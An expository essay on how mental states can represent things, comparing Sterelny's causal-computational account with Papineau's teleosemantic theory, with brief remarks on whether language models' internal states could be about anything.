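# How mental states represent things, and whether computers can: Sterelny's and Papineau's accounts

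## How a physical state can be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about the weather has it, and so does a wish for chocolate or a newspaper report of an election. The term is broader than "intention". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, beliefs, hopes and hatreds have intentionality just as much as intentions do. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, and philosophers have argued ever since over whether a purely physical thing, such as a brain or a computer, could have it.

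Kim Sterelny and David Papineau both think that a brain state can be about something, and each has tried to explain how in terms a natural scientist could accept. Sterelny builds on computation, causal links between thinkers and their surroundings, and the evolution of flexible thought. Papineau builds on natural selection and the success of action. Neither designed his account for language models, the programs behind chatbots, but both accounts set conditions that one can apply to such a program.

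Papineau opens the third chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, with his belief that Lima is the capital of Peru. If this belief is an arrangement of neurons, how does it come to be about a city he has never seen, on another continent? His later chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) adds thoughts about the moons of Saturn and about a past event, England's winning the World Cup in 1966.

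People can think about things that are distant in space or time and, more puzzlingly, about things that do not exist. In 1911 Brentano compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both must exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar if he had not existed. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. Many readers love Anna Karenina, for example, although she is fictional.

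In 1957, Roderick Chisholm used this to argue against physical accounts of the mind. He argued that a physical relation can hold only between things that exist, as the sun can shine on a garden only if there is a sun and a garden. Thoughts can be about things that don't exist, so being about something cannot be a physical relation. People often credit the argument to Brentano, but an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* attributes it to Chisholm, and Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, complains that analytic philosophers have misread Brentano more generally. One reply is that a thought of a unicorn could consist of simpler thoughts, of horses and horns, whose objects do exist. This reply has well-known problems, and even if it works, it doesn't explain how a thought can be about a horse.

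### Content, vehicle and error

The content of a state is what it represents, for example, that there is a hawk nearby. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content. Very different vehicles can carry the same content. In Papineau's example, the claim that Elvis Presley once visited Paris can be carried by sound waves, marks on paper or a pattern of activity in somebody's neurons.

A belief's truth condition is how the world must be for the belief to be true. For the belief that Elvis went to Paris, Papineau pictures a line through all the ways things might have been, separating those in which Elvis went from those in which he didn't. Desires are neither true nor false, so they have a satisfaction condition instead, which is the result that would fulfil the desire. A desire for water, for example, is fulfilled by getting some water.

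Misrepresentation occurs when a state is false or inaccurate but keeps its content. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street out of the corner of your eye and take it for a cat. The vehicle is whatever happens in your brain, and its content is *cat*. The thing you are trying to identify, which the Stanford entry calls the target, is paper. You are wrong because the content doesn't match the target. If the state's content had changed to *crumpled paper*, you would have been right.

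A theory of content has to allow for such mistakes. Smoke in an unspoiled forest "means" fire, and a child's spots "mean" measles, but only in the sense that the one does not occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. Beliefs are like the sentence in this respect. A state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun, so a theory that treats belief like smoke, with no possibility of falsehood, does not explain belief.

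A sentence about Elvis gets its content from the way English speakers understand its words. Papineau thinks this explanation is a reasonable start but incomplete, because understanding the words consists in having a certain thought, and that thought has content too. If it got its content from a further thought that interprets it, the further thought would need interpreting in turn, and so on without end. Some states must therefore have content of their own. Philosophers call this original intentionality, in contrast to the derived intentionality of a sentence or a stop sign. Whether a state represents anything is a separate question from whether it is conscious, and Papineau discusses the two in separate chapters of *Philosophical Naturalism*, although many philosophers trace original intentionality to consciousness.

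### What functionalism leaves out

Papineau starts from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning what produces it, how it interacts with other internal states, and what behaviour results. For example, light from a kitchen tap reaches a thirsty woman's eyes and produces an internal state, B, while dryness in her mouth produces another, D. Together B and D move her hand to the tap. A functionalist could describe this process down to the last nerve cell without mentioning that B is about a tap or that D is a desire for water.

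This is Papineau's complaint. Functionalism supplies the "syntax" of mental states, meaning their internal causal structure, and omits their "semantics", meaning their relation to the world. (John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule and understands none of them, presses a related charge against computers.)

A functionalist may object that functionalists constantly refer to content, since they predict actions from "the belief that *p*" and "the desire that *q*". Papineau replies that these phrases serve only as labels. Some philosophers identify the content of a state with a set of possible worlds, that is, of complete ways things might be. The content of a desire for some result G is then the set of worlds in which G obtains, and the content of a belief that action F will cause G is the set of worlds in which F does cause G. To predict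 whether the agent will do F, a functionalist needs only to compare the two sets. Whether the actual world belongs to each set determines whether the belief is true and the desire satisfied, but it makes no difference to the prediction. Any other system of labels with the same structure would predict the same behaviour.

Saying that having a belief partly consists in facts outside the head also does little to explain how the belief can be about something. John McDowell suggested that the puzzle goes away once we stop thinking of beliefs as things inside people. Papineau answers that being solvent, popular or married also involves things outside a person's head, yet none of these states represents anything.

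A more promising repair is to lengthen the causal chains. The functionalist's account began at the sense organs and ended with bodily movement. It could instead begin with the objects people perceive and end with the results of their actions. A belief would then be about whatever in the world causes it, and a desire would be for whatever it brings about.

Papineau thinks this proposal fails outright. A real ice-cream can cause the belief that there is an ice-cream in front of you, but so can a plastic one or a hologram. If the belief is about whatever causes it, then its content is *a real ice-cream or a plastic one or a hologram or anything else that might fool you*, and someone fooled by the plastic one believes something true. Desires raise the same problem, because actions have side effects. A man who buys an ice-cream may also stain his shirt, and the proposal implies that he wanted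 the stain too.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s; a disjunction is a statement of the form "this or that". The argument, as set out in the current version of the entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), starts from the simplest causal theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose a small fox causes the state in Joan one evening. Then cats don't always cause it, so its content cannot be *cat*. The best remaining candidate is *cat or small fox*, which makes Joan's belief true. Every apparent error widens the content in this way, so the theory leaves no room for error.

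In 1977 Dennis Stampe proposed something like counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This rules out many of the cases in which a fox causes the thought, along with thoughts caused by drugs or electrodes in the brain. It does not rule out the image on the retina, which comes between the dog and the thought even in normal conditions, so the theory gives no reason to say that the thought is about the dog rather than the image. Nor does it rule out the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which can cause a thought of dogs in normal conditions with no dog present. Fodor raised a further objection that seems harder to answer. Even if the state means *dog* in good light, a rule about good light does not settle what it means in bad light. It must still mean *dog* there, because otherwise people who take a fox for a dog in bad light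 would not be making a mistake.

### Selected functions

The causal theorist lacks a way to sort the right causes from the wrong ones without assuming that the state already means something. Papineau looks for one in biology. He proposes that a belief has the biological purpose of accompanying a certain condition, and that this condition is the belief's truth condition. The proposal depends heavily on "purpose", which sounds like the kind of mental notion he set out to explain.

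A thing's selected function is the effect for which a selection process kept it, or kept things of its type. The standard example is the heart, which constantly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) gives the evolutionary reason. Pumping blood, unlike thumping, helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, so it is among the causes of the hearts that exist today. This process requires no foresight, since the mutations behind the first hearts did not happen *in order* to move blood. The function explains only why hearts lasted once they had appeared.

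Papineau holds that the purpose of A is to do B if and only if A is now present because a past selection process selected items that do B. He says that readers who dislike the word "purpose" can talk about selection instead. He also allows for selection within a single lifetime. A pigeon that has learned to press a bar presses it in order to get food, because food followed its earlier presses. Papineau thinks that learning can give beliefs and desires purposes in the same way, so his theory does not require every representation to be innate.

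Selected functions differ from mere causes in that a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting melatonin is still its function. Failure can even be the usual outcome. Papineau observes that nearly every sperm dies without fertilizing an egg, but fertilization is the function of sperm. Being useful by luck, however, does not give a thing a function. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of noses, which hold up spectacles, though nobody supposes they evolved to do so. If having a content is something like having a function, then a false belief is something like a gland that does not secrete, because both fall short of a standard set by their history.

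The heart's pumping circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. Papineau follows Karen Neander, another philosopher of biology, in identifying a part's function with the most immediate effect it contributes to the larger system. The heart may therefore still be performing its function if the lungs stop supplying oxygen. Being this specific will matter for beliefs, because "helps the animal survive" is too vague to be what any particular belief is about.

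Other philosophers define functions without history. Robert Cummins, the best-known of them, takes a part's function to be its contribution to some capacity of the whole system as it works now. By that definition, a heart too badly damaged to circulate blood lacks that function rather than malfunctioning. Cummins accepts this result, and some who share his approach deny that biology needs a notion of malfunction at all. Theorists who want to explain error in thought as a failure of function cannot use this definition. This is why theorists of content prefer the historical one, but it does not show that biologists must prefer it too.

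### Three natural relations

In *Naturalistic Representation*, a review of an earlier book by Papineau, Michael Devitt (1991) sorted naturalistic theories of representation by the relation between mind and world that each uses. In his view there are three such relations, all causal. A theory can explain what a state represents by what caused that particular state, by what reliably causes states of the same type, or by the purpose of states of that type (or of the mechanism that produces them), with purpose explained in Darwinian terms.

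Photographs show the appeal of explaining what a state is about by what caused that particular state. A photograph may resemble the identical twins Judy and Trudy equally, but it is of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Tree rings illustrate reliable causation. A trunk normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings indicate twelve years, whatever happened to this particular tree. The heart is the model for accounts based on purpose.

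The three can give different answers about the same state. Suppose a plastic cone in a shop window makes a child think an ice-cream is in front of her. If only the cause of this particular thought counts, the thought is about plastic. If reliable causes count, the answer depends on what usually produces such thoughts in her, so a child who lives above a toyshop might be thinking about toys. If purpose counts, the answer depends on which circumstances figured in the selection of thoughts of this type, and plastic cones need not change it, however many there are.

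Devitt allows that different cases may involve different relations. Some concepts depend on others, so a person can think about paediatricians by using the concepts *doctor* and *child*. But concepts cannot all get their content from other concepts, so some thoughts must connect with the world directly. Devitt argues that a naturalist can explain that connection only through causal relations of these kinds, or combinations of them. He classes Papineau's theory with those that appeal to purpose.

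### Programs, networks and language models

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out on stored data. In a traditional program, a person has written out each step. In a neural network, people write only the framework, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training sets the weights. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, but the numbers the units compute vary with the input. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is called an activation vector.

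A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a text. To produce a reply, the computer picks one of the probable fragments, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training usually begins with pre-training, which adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next fragment more probable across a vast body of existing text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further, using example answers, people's ratings of competing answers, or rewards for completing a task, such as writing code that passes its tests. Researchers with access to a model can record its activation vectors and trace how each affects the output. Papineau was writing about brains and the comparison is not his, but a complete record of this kind would closely resemble the functionalist's story of the woman at the tap. It would give the causes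 and effects of every internal state, and a reader could still ask whether any of those states was about anything.

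## Sterelny's first account: computation and causal links to the world

Kim Sterelny accepted functionalism and looked for a way to connect its inner states with the world. In *The Representational Theory of Mind*, Sterelny (1990) defended a physicalist theory of intelligence, one that explains intelligence by physical processes alone. The book is named after the view that thinking consists of processes operating on internal states that have content. He aimed to explain how one thought leads to another by computation, and what thoughts are about by their links to the world. He had already worked with Michael Devitt on how words come to stand for things. The first six chapters develop the theory, ending with "Explaining content", and the rest discuss rivals and objections.

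### Reasoning by shape

People's thoughts follow one another in ways that make sense given what they are about. Someone who believes that her keys are either in her coat or in the drawer, and then finds that they aren't in the coat, concludes that they are in the drawer. But a nerve cell responds to chemicals and voltages, not to the fact that some state is about keys, so it is not obvious how the physical workings of a vehicle could fit the content it carries.

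Logic offers a way for a mechanism to do this. Let P be a symbol for the keys' being in the coat and Q a symbol for their being in the drawer, and let ∨ mean "or" and ¬ mean "not". Suppose a machine has stored two strings of symbols, P ∨ Q and ¬P. It then takes these steps:

1. It searches the store for a string containing ∨ and finds P ∨ Q.
2. It copies the symbol to the left of ∨ and puts ¬ in front of the copy, which gives ¬P.
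3. It searches the store for a string of exactly that shape and finds one.
4. It adds the symbol to the right of ∨, which is Q, to the store as a new string.

The machine responds only to the shapes of the symbols and their order, yet the procedure cannot lead from truths to a falsehood. The keys might be in both places (if there are two sets), only in the coat, only in the drawer, or in neither. P ∨ Q rules out "neither", and ¬P rules out "both" and "only in the coat". That leaves "only in the drawer", so Q, which the machine wrote, is true. Computers follow such rules very fast. Jerry Fodor proposed that brains do something similar, with internal symbols like those of a language.

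This check didn't depend on what P and Q were about. The machine would take the same steps if P meant that there was a hawk in the oak and Q meant that there was a hawk in the elm. The steps don't settle what ∨ means either. They would still be valid if it meant "and", because Q follows from "P and Q". Adding a rule that lets the machine write P ∨ Q whenever it has stored P would rule out "and", since P can be true when Q is false. Enough rules like these might fix the meaning of the logical words, but no rule for rearranging symbols will make P about keys.

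If the shapes of the symbols explain everything the thinker does, psychologists may have no reason to care what the symbols are about. Devitt discusses Oedipus, who could believe that Jocasta is on the bed without believing that Mum is on the bed. The two beliefs have the same truth condition, since Jocasta is his mother, but they would make him behave very differently. To explain his behaviour we need to know which symbol he is using, and the truth condition seems to add nothing.

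Devitt finds Hartry Field's answer the most promising. We use other people's beliefs to learn about the world. If a colleague who has just come indoors believes that it is raining, you can usually conclude that it is, but only if you know what her belief is about. You couldn't infer anything about the weather from the shapes of the symbols in her head alone. Devitt and Sterelny tried to develop this idea in 1987, but Devitt concedes that the details have proved very hard. He also denies that a symbol's inner role and its link to the world are separate ingredients of meaning. Even a simple perceptual concept needs some inner processing before anything outside can affect it in the right way, so the inner role is already part of what gives the concept its reference.

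### What, how and in what material

Sterelny's third chapter is called "Representation, computation, and implementation". In the fourth, he shows "the theory in action" with the neuroscientist David Marr's work on vision and Fodor's on the organization of the mind. Marr, whose book *Vision* came out in 1982, separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry out those steps.

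In edge detection, for example, an eye or a camera supplies only the brightness at each of many points, and the visual system has to find where one object stops and another begins. It computes where brightness changes sharply. This is worth computing because brightness often changes sharply at the boundary of an object, though it also does so at the edge of a shadow.

In 1980, Marr and Ellen Hildreth proposed a method for finding edges that blurs the image slightly and then measures how the rate of change in brightness varies from point to point. Leaving out the blurring, suppose six points in a row have brightness 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the differences between those numbers are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The switch from positive to negative shows that the edge is between the third and fourth points.

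The *material* could be a silicon chip. In an animal, it could be cells in the eye that come close to doing the same subtraction, since they fire more when light falls on the centre of a small patch and less when it falls on the surrounding ring. This independence from material is a large part of why the computer appeals to functionalists as a model of the mind.

Content enters the explanation when we ask what the system computes and why. The subtractions would be the same if the six numbers recorded air pressure along a pipe, and the cells would behave the same way in a world where only shadows produced sharp changes in brightness. We can call the result a representation of an object's edge only if we consider how light and objects are related in the animal's environment. Philosophers still argue about whether the animal in the world of shadows would see something different or would only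 be wrong more often. Sterelny's fifth chapter, "Individualism", is named after one side of that argument, the view that psychologists should classify mental states by what is inside the head.

### Two challenges to symbols with content

Sterelny put eliminativism and connectionism in the half of the book on rivals and objections. Eliminativists think that there may be no beliefs or desires. Paul Churchland is the best-known eliminativist. In *Connectionism Rules, OK?*, a review of Churchland's essays that went online in 2010, Sterelny describes him as suspecting that the psychology of belief and desire is "hopelessly false". If Churchland is right, nobody needs a theory of how beliefs get their content.

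Field's point about learning from other people gives some reason to resist eliminativism, since we could hardly get so much reliable information from beliefs that nobody had. But it doesn't prove that beliefs exist, because a false theory can be very useful. Sailors navigated well for centuries by treating the stars as fixed to a sphere that turns around the Earth, and the eliminativist can explain our success with beliefs in a similar way.

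Connectionists model thinking with neural networks. *Connectionism Reconsidered* cites Sterelny's book as one of several philosophical texts that mention a well-known attraction of these models, their supposed likeness to the brain. The models pose a real challenge to the picture of reasoning by shape. A network normally contains no string with ∨ in the middle for a rule to match, and what it does depends on thousands of weights acting at once. If brains work like that, the four steps above poorly describe how a person finds her keys.

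But connectionism doesn't remove the problem of content. If a pattern of activity in a network represents keys, the connectionist still needs a theory of how the pattern's connection to the world makes it represent keys. Plastic keys and pictures of keys will also cause the pattern, just as they cause a symbol for keys.

### Grounding and borrowing

Sterelny's best-known work on that connection is *Language and Reality*, a textbook he wrote with Devitt. In the second edition, Devitt and Sterelny (1999) treat a theory of language as an empirical theory like any other, and people as complex parts of the physical world. Their account of reference develops ideas of Keith Donnellan, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

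An older view was that a name refers to whatever fits the description its user has in mind. "Aristotle", for example, would refer to whoever taught Alexander the Great. But people often know too little for this to work, or have their facts wrong. Many people who use the name "Feynman" could say only that he was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from thousands of others, yet they still refer to him. And if historians found that somebody else had taught Alexander, they would have discovered something about Aristotle, not that "Aristotle" had been the other man's name all along.

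On the causal-historical theory, reference starts with a grounding. Aristotle's contemporaries met him, and his presence caused the thoughts to which they attached his name. Other people then borrowed the reference by picking up the name in conversation, and others borrowed it from them. A chain of such borrowings links a student who comes across the name today to Aristotle, so her beliefs are about him even if she is wrong about nearly everything he did.

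Words for natural kinds, such as "horse" or "gold", work in much the same way, except that the word is grounded in a few samples and then applies to everything of the same kind. Donnellan, Kripke and Putnam were writing about language, and Devitt extended the idea to thought, so that a person's concept of Aristotle can refer to him through the same chain. Stich (1992) lists Devitt and Sterelny's theory of content as one inspired by the causal theory of reference, separately from theories based on reliable causes or biological purpose.

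Devitt thinks a borrower has to know very little. His opponents, the causal descriptivists, think borrowers must have some indirect way of specifying what the name refers to, for instance as whatever the person they heard it from was talking about. In a much later chapter, *Michael Devitt, Cultural Evolution and the Division of Linguistic Labour*, Sterelny doubts that intuitions about particular cases can settle the matter, and turns to research on how people learn from one another. He finds Devitt's view plausible when one generation passes words on to the next, because the learner's surroundings give a lot of support. For words that spread within a generation, he leans towards the causal descriptivists' view.

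However, borrowing can only pass on a reference that already exists, so the theory depends on what happens at the grounding. Sterelny gave the main difficulty with grounding its name.

### The qua problem

Suppose that a few horses ground my concept *horse*. Each of them is also a mammal and a vertebrate. The "qua problem" is to explain why the concept refers to all horses and only horses, rather than to all mammals ("qua" is Latin for "as" or "in the capacity of"). Devitt traces the problem to a paper that Sterelny published in 1983, though Papineau had noticed it for natural-kind terms in 1979. Devitt and Sterelny's own example was an echidna, which is also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate.

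Devitt adds that the problem extends beyond natural kinds. The same animals may be pets, investments or brown things, and they certainly belong to the odd class of things that are either horses or cows. Causation doesn't determine which of these categories the thought is about, because the animal standing in the field when the thought occurred can belong to several of them at once. Similarly, the history that makes a photograph one of Judy and not of her twin doesn't determine whether it is a picture of a twin, a woman or a mammal.

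More samples help only partly. If some of the later horses are grey, *brown thing* drops out, but every horse is a mammal, so no number of horses will exclude *mammal*. People's habit of applying "horse" to some things and not to others, such as cows, could exclude it, but then the groundings alone would no longer fix the reference. The habit is also imperfect. A muddy zebra will occasionally make someone think *horse*, so the disjunction problem comes back. Devitt regards the problem of error as a version of the qua problem, because he thinks that in both cases the theory relies on some intentionality that it hasn't explained.

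Many philosophers have responded by combining causes with descriptions. On this hybrid view, the person who grounds the word must also think of the sample in a certain way, perhaps as some kind of animal. That excludes *investment* and *brown thing*. It also explains how a word can fail to refer. Suppose a traveller mistakes a shadow on a hillside for an animal and names it. On the hybrid view he has named nothing, which seems closer to the truth than the purely causal view that he has named the shadow.

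But the traveller's concept *animal* now needs an explanation. If it refers because of its own groundings, the qua problem arises for it too, since every animal is also a living thing and a physical object. If it depends on a further description, the concepts in that description need explaining in turn. Sterelny proposed a solution in 1983 and another with Devitt in 1987, but in 1991 Devitt, who had helped to build the theory, judged that none of the attempts "seems to come close".

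### Fodor's rival theory

Fodor hoped to identify what a thought refers to without appealing to groundings or biological purpose. He accepts that both horses and the occasional cow cause the thought *horse*. But he claims that the connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, and not the other way round. If horses no longer caused the thought, cows wouldn't either. But horses would still cause it if the thinker stopped mistaking cows for horses, perhaps after getting better glasses. Fodor calls this one-way relation asymmetric dependence, and concludes from it that the thought refers to horses.

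The theory has a clear advantage over those that rely on normal conditions. A question about an animal named Fido can make someone think of dogs even in normal conditions, but presumably only because dogs themselves cause such thoughts, so the question is not part of what the thought is about. For the same reason, a fox mistaken for a dog in bad light is not part of what the thought is about either.

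Devitt objects that he can't find a clear case in which the dependence holds. Horses, muddy zebras and the odd cow all have what he calls "horsy looks", and people think *horse* because of those looks. The basic connection then seems to be between the thought and anything that looks like a horse. By Fodor's test, the thought would refer to horses, muddy zebras and the odd cow alike, which is the result Fodor wanted to avoid.

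Fodor replies that he needs only a possible explanation. Brentano's followers had argued that no natural relation could make a thought be about something, and one coherent candidate is enough to refute them. Devitt grants this but wants to know what actually makes thoughts about horses refer to horses. One might argue that the causal dependence must exist, since these thoughts clearly refer to horses and a naturalist can explain this only by causes. Devitt calls this "naturalistic desperation". He is even more doubtful about applying the theory to every concept, as Fodor does, because it is hard to believe in a law by which paperweights cause thoughts of paperweights.

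According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's laws hold only for an "intact" perceiver and thinker, presumably someone whose senses and mind are working properly. If "working properly" means doing what selection favoured, then Fodor's account relies on biological purpose after all. To avoid this, he would need a different definition.

### Flies, horses and doctors

Sterelny himself appealed to selection in the 1990 book. A leopard frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and for simplicity philosophers usually pretend that it eats only flies. The question is whether the brain state that triggers the snap represents a fly or a small dark thing. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, lists Sterelny among those who answer by asking what would have evolved in other circumstances. If the small dark things in the frogs' environment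 had been pellets instead of flies, the mechanism would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism sensitive to red triangles. The mechanism was therefore selected for catching flies, and Sterelny concluded that the state represents a fly.

The argument chooses between two descriptions of the same object, "fly" and "small dark thing", which groundings could not do. Artiga points out that the reasoning is very similar to Fodor's, since both depend on which connection would remain if two things that normally go together were separated. The frog's history, however, gives some independent reason to believe the answer, because a frog that swallowed pellets would starve whatever anyone thought its brain states meant. But Ruth Millikan, who also defends selected functions, used the same kind of argument to conclude that the state represents food,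 so it does not obviously lead to *fly*.

Critics also bring up more contrived contents. Selection seems unable to distinguish *fly* from *fly or flying pig*, for example, because no frog ever met a flying pig. As Artiga reports in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Sterelny replied that separating natural properties from artificial ones is a problem for philosophy in general. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" is the usual example. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and scientists have to set "grue" aside just as theorists of content have to set aside *fly or flying pig*.

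That seems fair, and it would also deal with part of the qua problem, since *horse or cow* is an artificial class of the same sort. It doesn't help with *mammal*, which is as natural a class as *horse*.

Selection may not explain the content of every concept. It is hard to see how the evolution of frogs or people could have favoured thoughts about Aristotle or paediatricians as such. People learn these concepts, so any selected functions those concepts have would need to come from selection in learning, which Papineau allows, or from something similar. The causal-historical theory has the opposite limitation. It suits a student who has picked up a name from a book, but not a frog, which neither uses names nor learns them from others.

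For such reasons Devitt expects descriptions to explain some concepts, such as *paediatrician*, and borrowing to explain others, such as *Aristotle*. Only concepts that depend neither on a person's other concepts nor on other people's need a direct link with the world. Devitt found such serious problems with reliable causes and with groundings that he recommended looking "tolerantly" at theories based on purpose, including Papineau's, but he warned that they would need a lot of tolerance.

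## Papineau's theory: desires, beliefs and successful action

Devitt asked for this tolerance in a review of *Reality and Representation* (1987), in which Papineau developed a theory from his earlier paper *Representation and explanation* (1984). In the paper, he argued that functionalists must also ask what the parts of the cognitive mechanism are for, and that they could not rely instead on simple causal facts or on the social usefulness of interpreting one another. Millikan published a theory of the same kind in 1984. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* dates teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by selected functions, to these mid-1980s works.

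Papineau gave a more detailed version in 1993, in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. He holds that a desire is for the result that led selection to favour it, and that a belief is true in the circumstances where acting on it will satisfy desires. Most of the chapter explains why he needs both accounts and why the account of desire must come first.

### Doing something and getting what you want

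Field thought that we need truth conditions in order to learn about the world from other people's beliefs. Papineau gives a different reason, which Devitt traces to Putnam: we need truth to explain why people get what they want. In the 1993 chapter, Papineau contrasts two patterns of explanation:

- **(A)** X wants G and thinks that doing F will bring G about. Therefore X does F.
- **(B)** X wants G and thinks that a certain action will bring G about, and X is right. Therefore X gets G.

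Pattern (A) explains why the thirsty woman's hand moves to the tap. Her belief need not be true for this, because she would reach for the tap even if the water company had cut off the supply. Pattern (B) explains why she gets water, which requires her belief to be true. Functionalists work only with (A), so it is not surprising that they find no use for representation.

Someone might object that (B) doesn't need truth either, since we could just say that she turned the tap and that turning the tap produces water. Papineau grants that this may be right, but he thinks it misses that many successful actions have true beliefs in common. One person gets an ice-cream because she correctly believes the shop is open, and another because he correctly believes there is an ice-cream within reach, though they rely on different facts and move in different ways. Papineau doesn't rely heavily on this argument,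 since people rarely agree about how much a general pattern of explanation is worth. He only wants to know what truth contributes to an explanation when we use it.

### One equation with two unknowns

If truth is what makes actions succeed, perhaps we can define it that way:

- **(C)** A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them.

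Frank Ramsey suggested something like this in 1927, and Hugh Mellor, J. T. Whyte and others have since defended versions of it. An example shows the appeal of this view, called success semantics. If you go to the fridge because you want ice-cream, your action will succeed as long as there is ice-cream in the fridge, which is what you believed.

But (C) takes it for granted that desires are for things, and this needs explaining as much as the fact that beliefs are about things. Adding a matching principle for desires doesn't help:

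- **(D)** A desire's satisfaction condition is whatever result must follow from actions based on the desire when the beliefs behind them are true.

Now (C) explains beliefs by means of desires, and (D) explains desires by means of beliefs. Papineau points out that both express a single principle:

- **(E)** Actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires that they serve.

He compares this to a single equation with two unknowns. If all you know is that x + y = 10, you can rewrite it as x = 10 − y or y = 10 − x, but you still can't work out what x is. Suppose a traveller boards a plane because she wants to go to Lima and believes that the plane goes there. We could instead interpret her as wanting to go to Cairo and believing that the plane goes there. (E) would still hold, because if the plane did go to Cairo she would get what she wanted. She actually lands in Peru, but this doesn't contradict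 (E), which covers only actions based on true beliefs, because on the second interpretation her belief was false.

Papineau also imagines a woman who keeps feeling a desire that takes her to a certain spot in a park. She isn't sure whether she goes for the flowers or the restful atmosphere, and he supposes that nothing in everyday psychology settles the matter. He doesn't work through the possible interpretations, but it is easy to do. Her action depends on the desire and on a belief about what she will find there.

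| Her desire is for | Her belief is true if the spot has | Does (E) hold? |
|---|---|---|
| flowers | flowers | Yes |
| quiet | quiet | Yes |
| flowers | quiet | No, because a quiet spot may have no flowers |
| quiet | flowers | No, because a spot with flowers may be noisy |

(E) rules out the mismatched interpretations but doesn't determine which of the other two is correct. Suppose that one day the flowers are in bloom and workmen are drilling beside them. Both interpretations fit (E), because if "flowers" is right, her belief is true and she gets what she wanted, and if "quiet" is right, her belief is false and she doesn't get it.

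Selection can settle whether she desires the flowers or the quiet. Perhaps she first came to the spot by accident, in winter, and the visits became a habit because the quiet calmed her. The desire then persists because it led to quiet, so it is a desire for quiet, and her belief is true if the spot is quiet. If the flowers had kept her coming back, it would be a desire for flowers, and her belief would be true if the spot had flowers. Papineau thinks there is a fact about which effect preserved the desire even if nobody knows it. His theory would be less able to settle what she desires if the flowers and the quiet had both helped and had always come together.

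### Starting with desires

So selection first fixes what a desire is for, and the desire then helps to fix what beliefs are about. Putting the two together gives Papineau's full account of truth conditions:

- **(F)** A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it produces will fulfil its biological purpose, which is to satisfy desires.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau explains why desires have to come first. A function is always an effect, and beliefs have no effects of their own. The belief that grass is green doesn't make people do anything in particular, because what they do with it depends on what they want. But a desire for ice-cream has the function of getting them to eat some.

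On this view the content of a belief depends on what it makes you do, not on what causes it. If a forgetful man goes to the fridge whenever he wants ice-cream, he believes that there is ice-cream in the fridge, even if his belief comes from what was there last week. This gives Papineau an answer to the disjunction problem. If a plastic ice-cream causes your belief and you act on it, you will get a mouthful of plastic, which doesn't satisfy a desire for ice-cream, so a plastic one doesn't make the belief true. The stained shirt doesn't satisfy the desire either, because the desire didn't persist by staining people's shirts.

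Desires can have a series of useful effects, however. The desire for sex may lead to sex, then conception, then offspring, and without the offspring natural selection would not have favoured the desire. That seems to make it a desire for offspring, which it often isn't. Papineau again follows Neander and counts only the most immediate effect, which here is sex. If a couple have sex and don't conceive, it doesn't follow that anything was wrong with their desire.

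He also explains why people want things like food, warmth and sex, and not simply as many descendants as possible. Our ancestors could hardly have worked out the best way to have descendants, but they could work out how to get warm, and in their circumstances people who kept warm generally had more descendants. People now pursue such goals even when doing so no longer has that result. For example, they still want chocolate after they have accepted that it only makes them fat.

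This account requires beliefs and desires to be real inner states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats talk of them as a way of saying that someone's behaviour suits her needs and surroundings, whatever is going on inside her. Papineau replies that selection can't favour states that don't exist. He thinks we have ordinary evidence that beliefs and desires do exist. People eat chocolate even when it is useless to them, which a creature that aimed only at leaving descendants wouldn't do. They can also work out that a new sweet shop sells chocolate, which an insect running through fixed routines couldn't do.

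### How learning can select

Natural selection cannot have favoured a desire for ice-cream as such, because for most of human history there was no ice-cream. Papineau relies on learning to explain desires like this. In the second chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism*, he suggests that learning must involve an innate tendency to strengthen the neural pathways that lead to certain results and to weaken the others. The pathways a person starts with depend on various accidents, including knocks on the head. They therefore vary more or less at random, as mutations do, and learning preserves the ones that work.

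Papineau imagines a group of animals that have learned to like bananas. They have experienced bananas together with pleasure, and this has preserved an inner state that leads them to get bananas. The state therefore has the function of getting bananas, which makes it a desire for them. Each animal then learns its own way of getting bananas down from a tree, and keeps using that method because it satisfies the desire. Evolution supplied only the mechanism for acquiring desires.

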